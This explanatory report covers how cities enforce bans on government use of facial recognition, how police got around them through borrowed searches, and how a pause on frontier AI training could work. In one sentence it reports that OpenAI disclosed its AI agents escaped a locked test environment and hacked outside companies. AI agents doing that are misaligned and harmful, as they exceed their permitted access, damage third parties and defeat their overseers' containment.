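# Enforcing bans on government use of AI and pauses on frontier AI training

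## What do a ban on government use and a pause on training each forbid?

A use ban forbids a government's own departments to buy, hold or use some kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system. If a city bans facial recognition in this way, its police department may not buy or run the software, even to identify a suspect filmed by a shop camera. A training pause would apply to the companies that build AI. It would forbid them to train models above a set size, either for a time or until conditions are met. A company with a new data centre could not start a planned training run above that limit, whatever it meant to do with the model.

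Cities in the United States have had use bans since 2019, and police behavior under them has been documented. No government has yet enforced a training pause. The evidence about enforcing one is weaker because it comes from proposals, technical studies and experience with export controls on computer chips.

### Faces, models and chips

Facial recognition is software that identifies or verifies a person by comparing an image of a face with stored images. Verifying means checking one face against one record, as a phone does before it unlocks. Police mostly want identification, in which the software compares a face from a camera still with a whole database and returns the most likely matches. The database matters as much as the software, because a department with access to a large one can search for people it has never photographed. Fortune (2019), citing a 2016 study at Georgetown Law, reported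 that databases open to law enforcement already covered half of Americans, and put the FBI's system at about 411 million photos.

Training is the process that produces an AI model. A language model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful pattern. Software feeds it text, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the numbers slightly, repeating this until the predictions are good. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. The same chips can do both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much computing five leading developers use, and its figure for each combines research, training and inference.

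Compute means the processing work that chips do, or the chips that do it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which is the number of chips, times the FLOP per second each one achieves in practice, times the seconds they run. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a large run gets perhaps a third of that. The total comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take one A100 more than 6,000 years at the same rate.

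Even a rich company can only partly make up for a lack of chips by training for longer. Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. After that, a bigger run will need more chips or faster ones. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, would take at least 200,000 chips. These chips are specialised and expensive. Because they differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing speed. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI, puts the price of 16 H100-equivalents at very roughly $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 200,000 H100-equivalents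 would cost about six billion dollars.

Frontier training means training at or near the largest scale and highest capability of the time, both of which rise quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. Anyone who writes a limit on training has to decide whether it should stay fixed as the frontier advances.

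### The four parts of enforcement

Enforcing either kind of limit takes a rule, a point at which someone can apply it, a means of detection and a penalty. The rule needs to be definite enough that two people looking at the same facts would agree on whether someone has broken it. Others can apply it when a potential violator needs something from them, such as a purchase order, a shipment of chips or a licence. Detection is needed for breaches that get past that point, and the penalty has to leave the violator worse off if it is to deter.

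The table gives the four parts for one example of each limit. The use ban comes from the code of the City and County of San Francisco (2019), along with the purchasing and audit rules that the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) ordinance introduced with it. The training pause comes from MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with details from the later MIRI summary.

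| | Use ban: San Francisco, in force | Training pause: MIRI's proposal, never enacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | No city department may obtain, keep, access or use facial recognition on city-issued software or devices, or information obtained from it there | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP; runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring |
| **Point of application** | The purchase: city buyers may not acquire surveillance technology until the Board of Supervisors has appropriated money for it under the ordinance | The chips: authorities track new ones, and owners must move clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to monitored sites |
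| **Detection** | Departments log any results they receive without asking and certify compliance each year; the city's Controller audits surveillance technology | Companies report code, data and estimated FLOP; inspectors work on site and check whether chips are training or running inference |
| **Penalty** | After 30 days' notice, people affected may sue the city for a court order and recover legal costs; there is no fine | The international authority can halt a monitored run; countries face sanctions and visa bans |

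The rule in the use-ban column has no minimum size, so a single search breaches it. The training rule forbids only runs above a compute threshold, so its reach depends on where the drafters set it. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4 above, so the agreement would forbid anyone to train another GPT-4, let alone a model at the current frontier. The European Union's AI Act, as Epoch AI notes, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". These models face extra duties but are not banned.

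Both limits also leave a good deal alone. San Francisco's ban does not cover private companies, as MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start* pointed out as soon as it passed. A shop there may still scan its customers' faces. A training pause would normally leave finished models in service, and it may allow some new training too. *Article IV* of a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* exempts training runs below 10²² FLOP from any oversight. It would also let the treaty's executive council make exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for things such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

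### Binding oneself and binding others

A city that bans facial recognition for its police is giving an order to its own employees. A city council that wants to enforce its ban has the legal authority to do so without anyone else's consent. The city also pays for the software, signs the contracts, and holds most of the records that would show a breach. The weakness is that the people who make the rule and the people who break it belong to the same government. In San Francisco, a successful plaintiff wins a court order against the city and legal costs paid from the city's budget, but the officer who ran the search may lose nothing under the ban itself.

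A training pause binds people outside the government that orders it. Companies are the easier group to bind, since a state can legislate for firms on its territory without their consent. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that the US government could require American companies to pause almost immediately, with little preparation. Their simplest version is to order the companies to spend all their compute on inference. People could still use existing chatbots, but the companies would have no compute left to train better ones. They call the proposal tentative and say it took less than a week's work. Someone would still have to check what the chips are doing. For a looser version of the rule, which would leave some compute for published safety research, they suggest outside auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

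A pause is harder to extend to other states, because no American law binds a laboratory in Beijing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on frontier developers to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused American organisations of fearmongering. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Guo's position is that China has no plans to slow its own development. The options are to persuade China to agree, to penalise it for refusing, or to pause without it.

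*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same book's companion site, proposes a far-reaching version of the second course. It would try to bind even countries that refuse to join, barring them from owning or operating chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. It also provides for "Protective Actions", which its dispute procedure is meant to minimize. Lifland and colleagues would start with a pause in the United States and seek international agreement later. They argue that an American pause would slow China anyway, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and worse methods to steal. The size of that effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying American work, and people who think little of it does will see a domestic pause as helping a rival.

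Rivalry also explains why a company's voluntary halt is a poor substitute for a training pause. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Like a city that bans its own use of AI, OpenAI was restricting itself, and it could resume training whenever it chose. In a prisoner's dilemma like this, every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Cities face little of this pressure over facial recognition. A city that gives it up may solve fewer crimes (how many is disputed), but it does not fall behind a competitor.

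### Who has asked for each

Civil liberties groups led the campaign for use bans. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists more than two dozen members of the coalition behind the city's ordinance, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Color of Change and Data for Black Lives. The coalition argued that government face surveillance would worsen discriminatory policing and discourage people from participating in civic life. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, answered at the time that good oversight and guidance could keep police use appropriate, as Fortune reported. The campaigners wanted to end government use rather than oversee it. A model law that ACLU of Northern California later wrote for other cities forbids departments to obtain, retain, access or use facial recognition or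 information obtained from it. By then more than half a dozen US cities had passed bans.

The call for a training pause became widely known in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter was not meant to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

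Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, among the first 1,100 or so signers. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio, Mila's founder and one of the most prominent researchers in the field, also signed. The total on the letter's page has since reached 31,810, but it should be treated with some caution because several early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying new names. The six months passed without a pause.

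Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its evidence that AI poses profound risks included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models. In their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argued that the harm is already happening and comes from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, likewise said that the letter's attention to hypothetical long-term risks distracted from regulation needed now. These critics are closer to the campaigners for use bans,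 because they focus on who uses a system and on whom, much more than on the size of the training run.

Mitchell also complained to Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She was right, because the letter gave no unit or test. A company could have disagreed in good faith with an inspector about whether its next model was covered. Later proposals partly fix this by counting FLOP, although FLOP measure the computation used to train a model and only loosely what it can do.

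By July 2026, many employees of frontier AI companies had backed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also describes the request as one for tools to use if slowing ever becomes necessary.

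The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 in early August. That is still a small part of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a tally from the day of publication, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were much more likely to sign than employees overall, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. In its endorsement, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too soft. He objected that security measures and oversight, two of the things the signers want time for, would be useless against machines that had begun to improve themselves.

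## How does a government stop its own departments from using an AI system?

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition is one subsection of Chapter 19B, the part of the city's administrative code that regulates surveillance equipment. Most of the chapter sets out how departments get permission to use such equipment. A department that wants licence-plate readers must write a policy for them, publish an assessment of their costs and their effect on civil liberties, and win a vote of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. A department cannot get permission for facial recognition this way, because the code makes it unlawful for departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" it.

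### Four verbs and a second ban

Each verb covers a different act. "Obtain" covers acquisition of any kind, including a gift. "Retain" covers software that a department already had when the law took effect. "Access" covers a tool on somebody else's server, which an officer might reach through a web page without the city owning a copy. "Use" covers the search itself. Because obtaining or retaining the software is enough for a breach, an auditor who finds it on a police computer does not have to prove that anyone ran a search.

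The same four verbs then apply to "any information obtained from" facial recognition. This second ban is meant to stop an agency from having another agency or a private party run a search that it may not run itself. Without it, a detective could send a photograph to a neighbouring county and get back a name.

Both bans are loosely drafted. They end with the words "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", which, read literally, leave out an app on an officer's own phone. They might even leave out a match that came from a county's software, since the city did not issue it. Two other subsections count against that second reading. One excuses a department that receives a match by accident, which would hardly be needed if outside matches were lawful anyway. Another lets departments receive information that outsiders gather with surveillance technology, "except as restricted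 by" the facial recognition ban, which makes sense only if the ban restricts some of it. City officials also read the ban as covering outside matches when one from a regional intelligence centre turned up in a 2020 criminal case, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021).

The ban applies to departments, and the district attorney and the sheriff do not count as departments while they investigate or prosecute, if they certify in writing that they need a particular technology. They must also explain how compliance would obstruct their work, or declare that explaining this would obstruct it. The certificate is a public record and the Board may call a hearing about it, but the code does not give the Board a veto. Federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port are also exempt.

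A department does not breach the ban if an officer receives an unexpected facial recognition match by email, as long as the department did not "request or solicit" the match and logs it in its Annual Surveillance Report. Much depends on how "solicit" is interpreted. A bulletin asking other agencies to identify a man in a photograph may not mention facial recognition, but the sender may expect someone to use it. The exception also does not require the department to delete the match, or to stop using it once someone realises where it came from. Despite its name, the Annual Surveillance Report is due only every two years after the first one.

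The annual certification is a limited check because it applies only to departments that possess facial recognition, usually as a feature of something else, and each department certifies itself. A police unit that relied on another agency's software would have nothing to certify. Reporting may also have weakened in 2026. Mission Local (2026) reported that the Board voted 7–4 in July for a 362-page clean-up of the city's codes, despite objections to changes in reporting requirements, including some on surveillance. Before the vote, Bultman (2026) warned in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that one provision would reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

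### Phones and other bundled features

The ban took effect in July 2019. Its definition of facial recognition includes software that helps verify a person's identity, which many phones use to unlock. Because even having the technology was a breach, a strict reading made it illegal for city employees to carry such a phone for work, even with the feature switched off.

The Board fixed this in December 2019 by a vote of 11–0. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors amendment, a department may keep a device or program that contains facial recognition on four conditions:

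- The manufacturer built the feature in as standard, and the department needs the other functions for essential city work.
- The department did not acquire the product for its facial recognition.
- Nobody can delete the feature.
- The department does not use it.

A department must complete paperwork before it buys a new product of this kind. Suppose the parks department wants tablets that unlock by face. It must first state in writing that it is not buying them for that feature. The city's purchasing officer must then state in writing that the feature is standard, that the tablets' other functions are necessary, and that the city cannot get the product without it. If the maker sells a version without face unlock, the city has to buy that one. The department later posts both statements on its website.

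Suppose the police want a program for storing video, and the vendor includes a tool that searches the footage for a face. The same findings apply, and because the program is itself surveillance technology, the Board must also have approved a policy for it. The city may then own the program, including the kind of tool the ban was meant to keep away from the police, and the only remaining barrier is the condition that nobody uses it. Relying on that condition is a minor concern for a phone, where face unlock only verifies the owner, but a serious one for the video program, because a search takes seconds and people outside the department will not see it.

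The amendment was still a sensible compromise. Without an exception for bundled features, the city could not have bought ordinary equipment, and its departments would probably have ignored the ban. But the exception makes the ban harder to audit. Instead of checking whether the city owns the software, an auditor has to find out why a department bought it and whether anyone has used it.

### What happens after a breach

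Anyone who wants to sue must first give the city 30 days' written notice, and the department can use that time to correct the violation. If it does, it posts a notice describing the correction, and the matter ends. If it does not, any person affected may ask a court for an injunction, a declaration that the city broke the law, or a writ of mandate, an order requiring a public body to carry out its legal duty.

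The December 2019 amendment also settled that no one can sue over a violation that is corrected in time. This works for a continuing breach, such as forbidden software on a department's computers, because the department can remove the software. It works less well for a single search, because by the time anyone complains, the officer has a name and may have made an arrest. The department can delete the match, tell the officer not to do it again and plausibly call the violation corrected, and it could do the same after the next search.

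The person affected also has to find out that the system was used. The Markup described arrests of protesters in Miami, a city without a ban, where police wrote in their reports only that they had identified suspects through "investigative means". Defence lawyers learned from journalists that police had used facial recognition.

Chapter 19B provides no fine, no damages for a person whom the police wrongly identify, and no discipline for the officer who ran the search. It also does not keep an unlawful match out of a criminal trial. For permitted technologies, the code requires each department's policy to list sanctions for misuse, but a banned technology has no policy and therefore no listed sanctions. General police discipline may still apply, though nothing in the chapter triggers it.

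### What San Francisco voters changed in 2024

In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which loosened Chapter 19B only for the police. Other departments still need the Board's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The police may now acquire or use it first and submit a policy within a year. They may keep using the technology after that year unless the Board passes an ordinance disapproving the policy, so inaction by the Board no longer blocks a new police tool.

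Proposition E did not repeal the ban on facial recognition. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so the one-year grace period does not cover it. It is less clear whether the ban still applies to police drones and public safety cameras. Proposition E removes police use of them from Chapter 19B, which contains the ban, as long as the chapters that govern them include an express exemption. SFist (2024) remarked in passing that the measure allows police drones with facial recognition. A lawyer for the city could defend that reading, but a lawyer for a suspect could answer that "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter" overrides the drone exemption too. The wording supports either argument, and another sentence in the measure could have settled the question.

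A further amendment, which took effect in January 2025, moved the job of drafting surveillance policies from a citywide technology committee to the departments that use the equipment. In return, the committee's staff must publish a count every six months of technologies in use without an approved policy, including those that the police hold under Proposition E.

### Three other wordings

The Minneapolis City Council's *Amending Title 2, Chapter 41 of the Minneapolis Code of Ordinances* (2021) focuses more on contracts. The city may not contract with a third party for access to facial recognition, including through a subscription to a service that runs on a vendor's computers. Nor may it make a contract that helps a third party improve its own facial recognition, for instance by supplying photographs. A separate clause forbids city staff to intentionally or knowingly "request, acquire, or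 use" information obtained from the technology. The word "request" is important because one police department can ask another for a favour without a contract. If staff receive a match by accident, they must stop using it when they discover its origin and delete it as far as the law permits, whereas San Francisco requires only a log entry.

Minneapolis also has stronger penalties. An employee who intentionally breaks the ban can be disciplined. Information from a violation is inadmissible in proceedings under the city's jurisdiction. This rule doesn't cover criminal trials, which take place in state courts. The city clerk reports identified violations to the council each year, without names. The remaining remedy is similar to San Francisco's, with a written notice, 30 days to correct the violation, and then a petition for a writ. The ordinance expressly disclaims liability for damages.

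The Minneapolis council chose a simpler rule for phones, which lets staff use face unlock on a device meant for one person. San Francisco's fourth condition, taken literally, forbids any use, so a city employee may carry the phone but may not unlock it by face.

Pittsburgh's council passed a much weaker law in September 2020. It is closer to a requirement for council approval than a flat ban, and the public safety director can waive it for up to 90 days in an emergency, according to PublicSource, a nonprofit newsroom in the city. The law, as quoted in The Markup, also exempts any technology that "another government entity" operates. Pennsylvania has such a system, JNET, which lets police throughout the state search driver's licence and prison photographs by face, and Pittsburgh's police were already using it. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for the bill but called it "irrelevant" for that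 reason.

An August 2020 draft, Pittsburgh City Council's *Ordinance amending and supplementing the Pittsburgh Code of Ordinances* (2020), would have addressed this gap by requiring council approval before public safety staff used information that "another entity" had obtained through facial recognition. That requirement would have covered JNET, but the law that passed a month later exempted it. Councilwoman Deborah Gross defended the bill as a first step that the council could strengthen later. That is a fair reason to pass something, but because of the exemption, the law did not restrict the system that police actually used.

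Other cities had the same problem as Pittsburgh. The Markup examined 17 local bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get facial recognition results from outside sources. In Alameda, California, an assistant city manager said the technology was not something the city "would be paying for or directly seeking". In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought officers could use results from other agencies and from businesses. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed, saying the city's law forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and has no exceptions. A police department will normally follow its own reading of a law until a court or the council corrects it, so a ban that explicitly forbids using outside results is stronger in practice than one that only implies it.

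Portland, Oregon's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus*, which the city council passed in September 2020, forbids bureaus to evaluate the technology or to "direct a non-City entity" to use it on the city's behalf. Bureaus also may not knowingly request or use information derived from it. A bureau that receives a match by accident must stop using the match at once and file a report giving the date and the source. The council then considers the report at a public hearing within 60 days of the discovery. Each bureau's director is responsible for enforcement, so the council at least has a specific person to question.

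On the same day, Portland's council banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. This affects police too, because a store that scans its customers can pass a name to an officer. The City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* lets an injured person claim the greater of damages or $1,000 per day of violation. A shop that scans faces unlawfully for a month could owe one customer about $30,000. A city bureau that did the same would get 30 days to stop. After that, a court could order it to comply, but the ordinance would not make it pay. Neither rule covers other governments, so a county sheriff may still run facial recognition searches in Portland.

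### A ban in general law

The European Union's AI Act binds police forces in every member state as well as private companies, whereas a city's orders to its staff apply only to them. Article 5 prohibits several practices, including police use of live facial recognition in public places. The Act calls this "real-time remote biometric identification", meaning identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement and without significant delay, by comparing them with a database. The definition includes short delays so that police cannot avoid the ban by holding the footage for a minute.

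The prohibition has large exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows three permitted purposes: finding missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must pass a national law to permit any of these, and police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

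Article 5 covers many more police forces than San Francisco's ban, but it does not prohibit a detective from taking a still image from last week's footage and searching a database for the face, which is the ordinary police use that American cities set out to stop. The Act puts systems for such searches in a separate category. It does prohibit anyone from building or expanding a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or from security cameras. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

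The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, left the rule on live identification in place. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine for a company that breaks them is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). No American city ban carries a penalty close to that. However, the Act lets each member state decide how far fines apply to public bodies, so a police force may face much less than a company would.

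### What the purchase catches

A purchase is a good place to apply a use ban because it involves people outside the department that wants the tool. Someone has to find the money, sign a contract and pay an invoice, and each step leaves a record that an auditor or a journalist can ask for later. In San Francisco the record starts earlier. Departments other than the police, who have been excepted since Proposition E, need the Board's approval before they apply for a grant to buy surveillance technology, and they must publish their policy and impact report at least 30 days before the Board's first public meeting on the matter. The news site 48 Hills, which plainly supports the law, calls it a success in *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) because supervisors and the public get to see what the police are acquiring, and the reports do exist.

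A search, by comparison, leaves a line in a log that the police keep, if it leaves anything.

Government staff can use an AI system without buying it by signing up for a free trial. Clearview AI scrapes photographs from the internet and sells police a tool for searching them by face. Emails that PublicSource obtained through a records request show that ten Pittsburgh officers signed up for trial accounts between December 2019 and December 2020. Seven had accounts in June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests. Someone breached the September law by logging into two officers' accounts after it passed. A police spokesperson said that commanders had not known about or approved the officers' use of Clearview, and that the searches had led to no arrests.

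Pittsburgh police told PublicSource in September 2020 that they had not bought any commercial facial recognition software. This was apparently true, and a check of the budget would have confirmed it. The city's law required approval before use as well as before acquisition, so the failure was in detection rather than in the law. Officers' Clearview accounts came to light only because BuzzFeed News published an investigation of Clearview's users in April 2021 and PublicSource followed it up. The department then told officers that they needed permission before starting a free trial.

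A department can also get around budget controls by bartering. In 2025 Milwaukee's police considered giving private companies 2.5 million jail booking photographs in exchange for search licences worth $24,000, according to The Marshall Project (2025). No money would leave the city's accounts, so a council that watched only spending could miss the deal. Milwaukee had no ban like those above, but Portland's ordinance would prohibit such a deal because it covers acquisition "with or without the exchange of monies or other consideration", including gifts. In Minneapolis the deal would break two clauses, because the city would be contracting for access and supplying photographs that could help a company improve its product.

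A ban is hard to enforce against small purchases, even when it covers them. San Francisco's chapter has no minimum price, so a $20 subscription needs approval just as a million-dollar contract does. But many governments let staff buy cheap items without competitive bids or a council vote, and an officer with a city payment card may never deal with anyone who knows about the ban. The purchase appears on a card statement, but a reviewer could easily miss it among thousands of others.

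If a vendor's update adds face search to video software that a city bought years ago, there is no new contract or invoice, and nothing prompts the written findings that San Francisco requires before a purchase. The four conditions still apply to the changed product, and using it to search for faces would still be unlawful, but the city has no routine point at which someone would notice the new feature. The city could require vendors by contract to give notice before they add facial recognition, or require them to leave it out of the city's version.

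A government can also ask its staff which AI systems they use. Portland's ordinance ordered every bureau to review whether its employees were using facial recognition and to report within 90 business days, with the results open to the public. Such a review can find trial accounts, gifts and new features that no purchasing officer has seen, if employees answer honestly. Portland required only one review, so it would have missed any trial accounts opened later.

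## How have police kept using facial recognition after a ban?

Officers in several cities have got around limits on facial recognition by sending a photograph to an agency that still has the technology and getting back a name. In such a borrowed search, another agency or a private party runs a tool that the agency that gets the result is not allowed to use itself. Because the police don't sign a contract or pay for the search, controls on software purchases don't apply.

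By May 2024, 21 American cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police use of facial recognition, according to the Security Industry Association, a trade group cited in The Washington Post (MacMillan, 2024). Reporters, lawyers and auditors have documented what police did afterwards in only a few of these places.

### Openings in six of seventeen bans

In January 2021, The Markup reviewed 17 bans and found that six left room for police to use facial recognition results from outside sources. The six cities were Pittsburgh, Alameda, Northampton, Boston and Easthampton in Massachusetts, and Madison in Wisconsin. The review drew on the laws and on interviews with officials, and it could not count the searches made this way.

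Northampton's police chief accepted facial recognition results from businesses as well as from other agencies, but a spokesman for Easthampton's police said the department could not use results from businesses. In Boston, an aide to Michelle Wu, the councillor who wrote the ban, confirmed that police might have access to facial recognition through other agencies.

Madison's police said officers could use facial recognition provided by businesses, even though the city's own staff could not run it. Rite Aid, Home Depot and Walmart had used or tested the technology in their stores by then. If a security guard gives an officer a name and a camera still, the officer may never ask how the guard knew the name. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police find it hard to trace their tips. An officer can therefore accidentally break a ban on using outsiders' facial recognition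 results, and Minneapolis and Portland allow for this by forbidding only knowing use.

### Austin's helper in Leander

When Austin's council banned facial recognition in June 2020, it tried to prevent police from having other agencies run searches for them. Its resolution covers both use of the technology and "information obtained" from it. The city manager can approve exceptions for imminent threats or danger.

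Austin officers then discovered that police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, had Clearview AI. MacMillan obtained emails between the two departments through public records requests and from anonymous sources. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers explicitly asked Leander to run a photograph at least six times. At least seven more times, Leander sent results without a clear request in the emails. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*, which summarised the investigation, described all 13 as requests. Austin's rule covers the information itself, so using any of the 13 results could be a breach, whoever suggested the search.

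One Leander officer, David Wilson, ran most of the searches, and Austin officers shared his name with one another. A detective wrote to him in December 2022 that the robbery unit had recommended him. Leander's contract with Clearview listed Wilson as the agency's "influencer" for the product. The practice seems to have spread among colleagues rather than starting separately with each officer, although nobody has shown that commanders knew of it.

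Some of the searches led to charges. After Wilson's department sent a set of photographs, an Austin officer replied, "That's him! Thank you very much." Prosecutors later charged the man in the pictures, John Curry Jr., with aggravated assault for allegedly rushing at someone with a knife. Another search, in August 2023, pointed to Tyrell Johnson as a suspect in the armed robbery of a 7-Eleven. Johnson said he was innocent. Prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had worn the same clothes in a video on social media. Both men were awaiting trial when MacMillan's article appeared.

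A spokeswoman for Austin's police said neither the department nor city officials had ever authorised these uses, and promised a review. The city said it had been unaware of the complaint and that investigations were under way, according to a local television report cited by Biometric Update.

Clearview's own rule also failed. The company forbids police customers to share access with anyone outside their agency, but its software made it easy to export results. In 2023 its chief executive told customers that it would restrict exports, partly because sharing hurt the business. Wilson appears to have kept pasting images into emails.

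### A bulletin and five requests in San Francisco

San Francisco's ban also covers facial recognition matches from outside sources, except those that a department did not "request or solicit". A 2020 case tested that exception. The city's police sent other agencies a bulletin with a photograph of a man they suspected of illegally firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), where federal, state and local agencies pool information, ran the photograph through a program called PhotoMatch and replied with a name. Police charged the man, and the San Francisco Chronicle reported the match that September.

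The police said they had not asked for a facial recognition search and that several officers had recognised the suspect before the match arrived. City officials objected to the match, but NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the city's ban did not apply to the centre, which ran such a search whenever it received a request to identify someone. An officer who knew this could get a search by sending an ordinary bulletin, which weakens the claim that the match was unsolicited.

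Chesa Boudin, the city's district attorney until 2022, told MacMillan that police commonly did this with "be on the lookout" flyers, which gave them plausible deniability. Police spokesman Evan Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and denied that the department routinely did it. The 2020 case shows that the method works. It is much harder to establish how often anyone used it deliberately, because a bulletin sent to get around the ban looks the same as any other.

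After the 2020 case, a spokesman said the department could not use any identification obtained through facial recognition. But in 2023 the department gave the Board of Supervisors a list of five requests that its officers had made to outside agencies. Two officers had asked a fusion centre (the same kind of office as NCRIC) to help identify suspects in robbery, aggravated assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021. One of them had also asked police in neighbouring Daly City about a stabbing suspect in 2021. None of the five searches returned a match.

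Sernoffsky accepted that the requests violated the ordinance and said that the department had not authorised them. Internal investigators examined all five requests. Sernoffsky would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone, because personnel matters are confidential. The city imposed no consequences on the department. The people in the photographs were also unlikely to sue, because without a match or an arrest they had no reason to suspect a search. Brian Hofer of Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, told MacMillan that stronger consequences were needed.

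### New York's fire marshal

New York City has no ban on facial recognition, but the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses. The department sets its own limits on searches in its facial recognition policy. The current version, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes comparing a picture of an unknown person with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. Detectives need special approval to search other collections. The police can change these limits because they wrote them, and a detective who ignores them breaks a departmental rule rather than a citywide ban.

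In April 2024, police were looking for a pro-Palestinian protester accused of throwing a rock at a pro-Israeli protester during a demonstration at Columbia University. Detectives got a fire marshal, an investigator in the city's fire department, to run a search with Clearview AI. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*, drawing on reporting by the news site The City, says the search led to Zuhdi Ahmed, a 21-year-old student at the City University of New York. The matching pictures showed Ahmed at a high school formal, in a school play and at graduation, and would not normally be in a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. He was charged with second-degree aggravated harassment, a misdemeanour.

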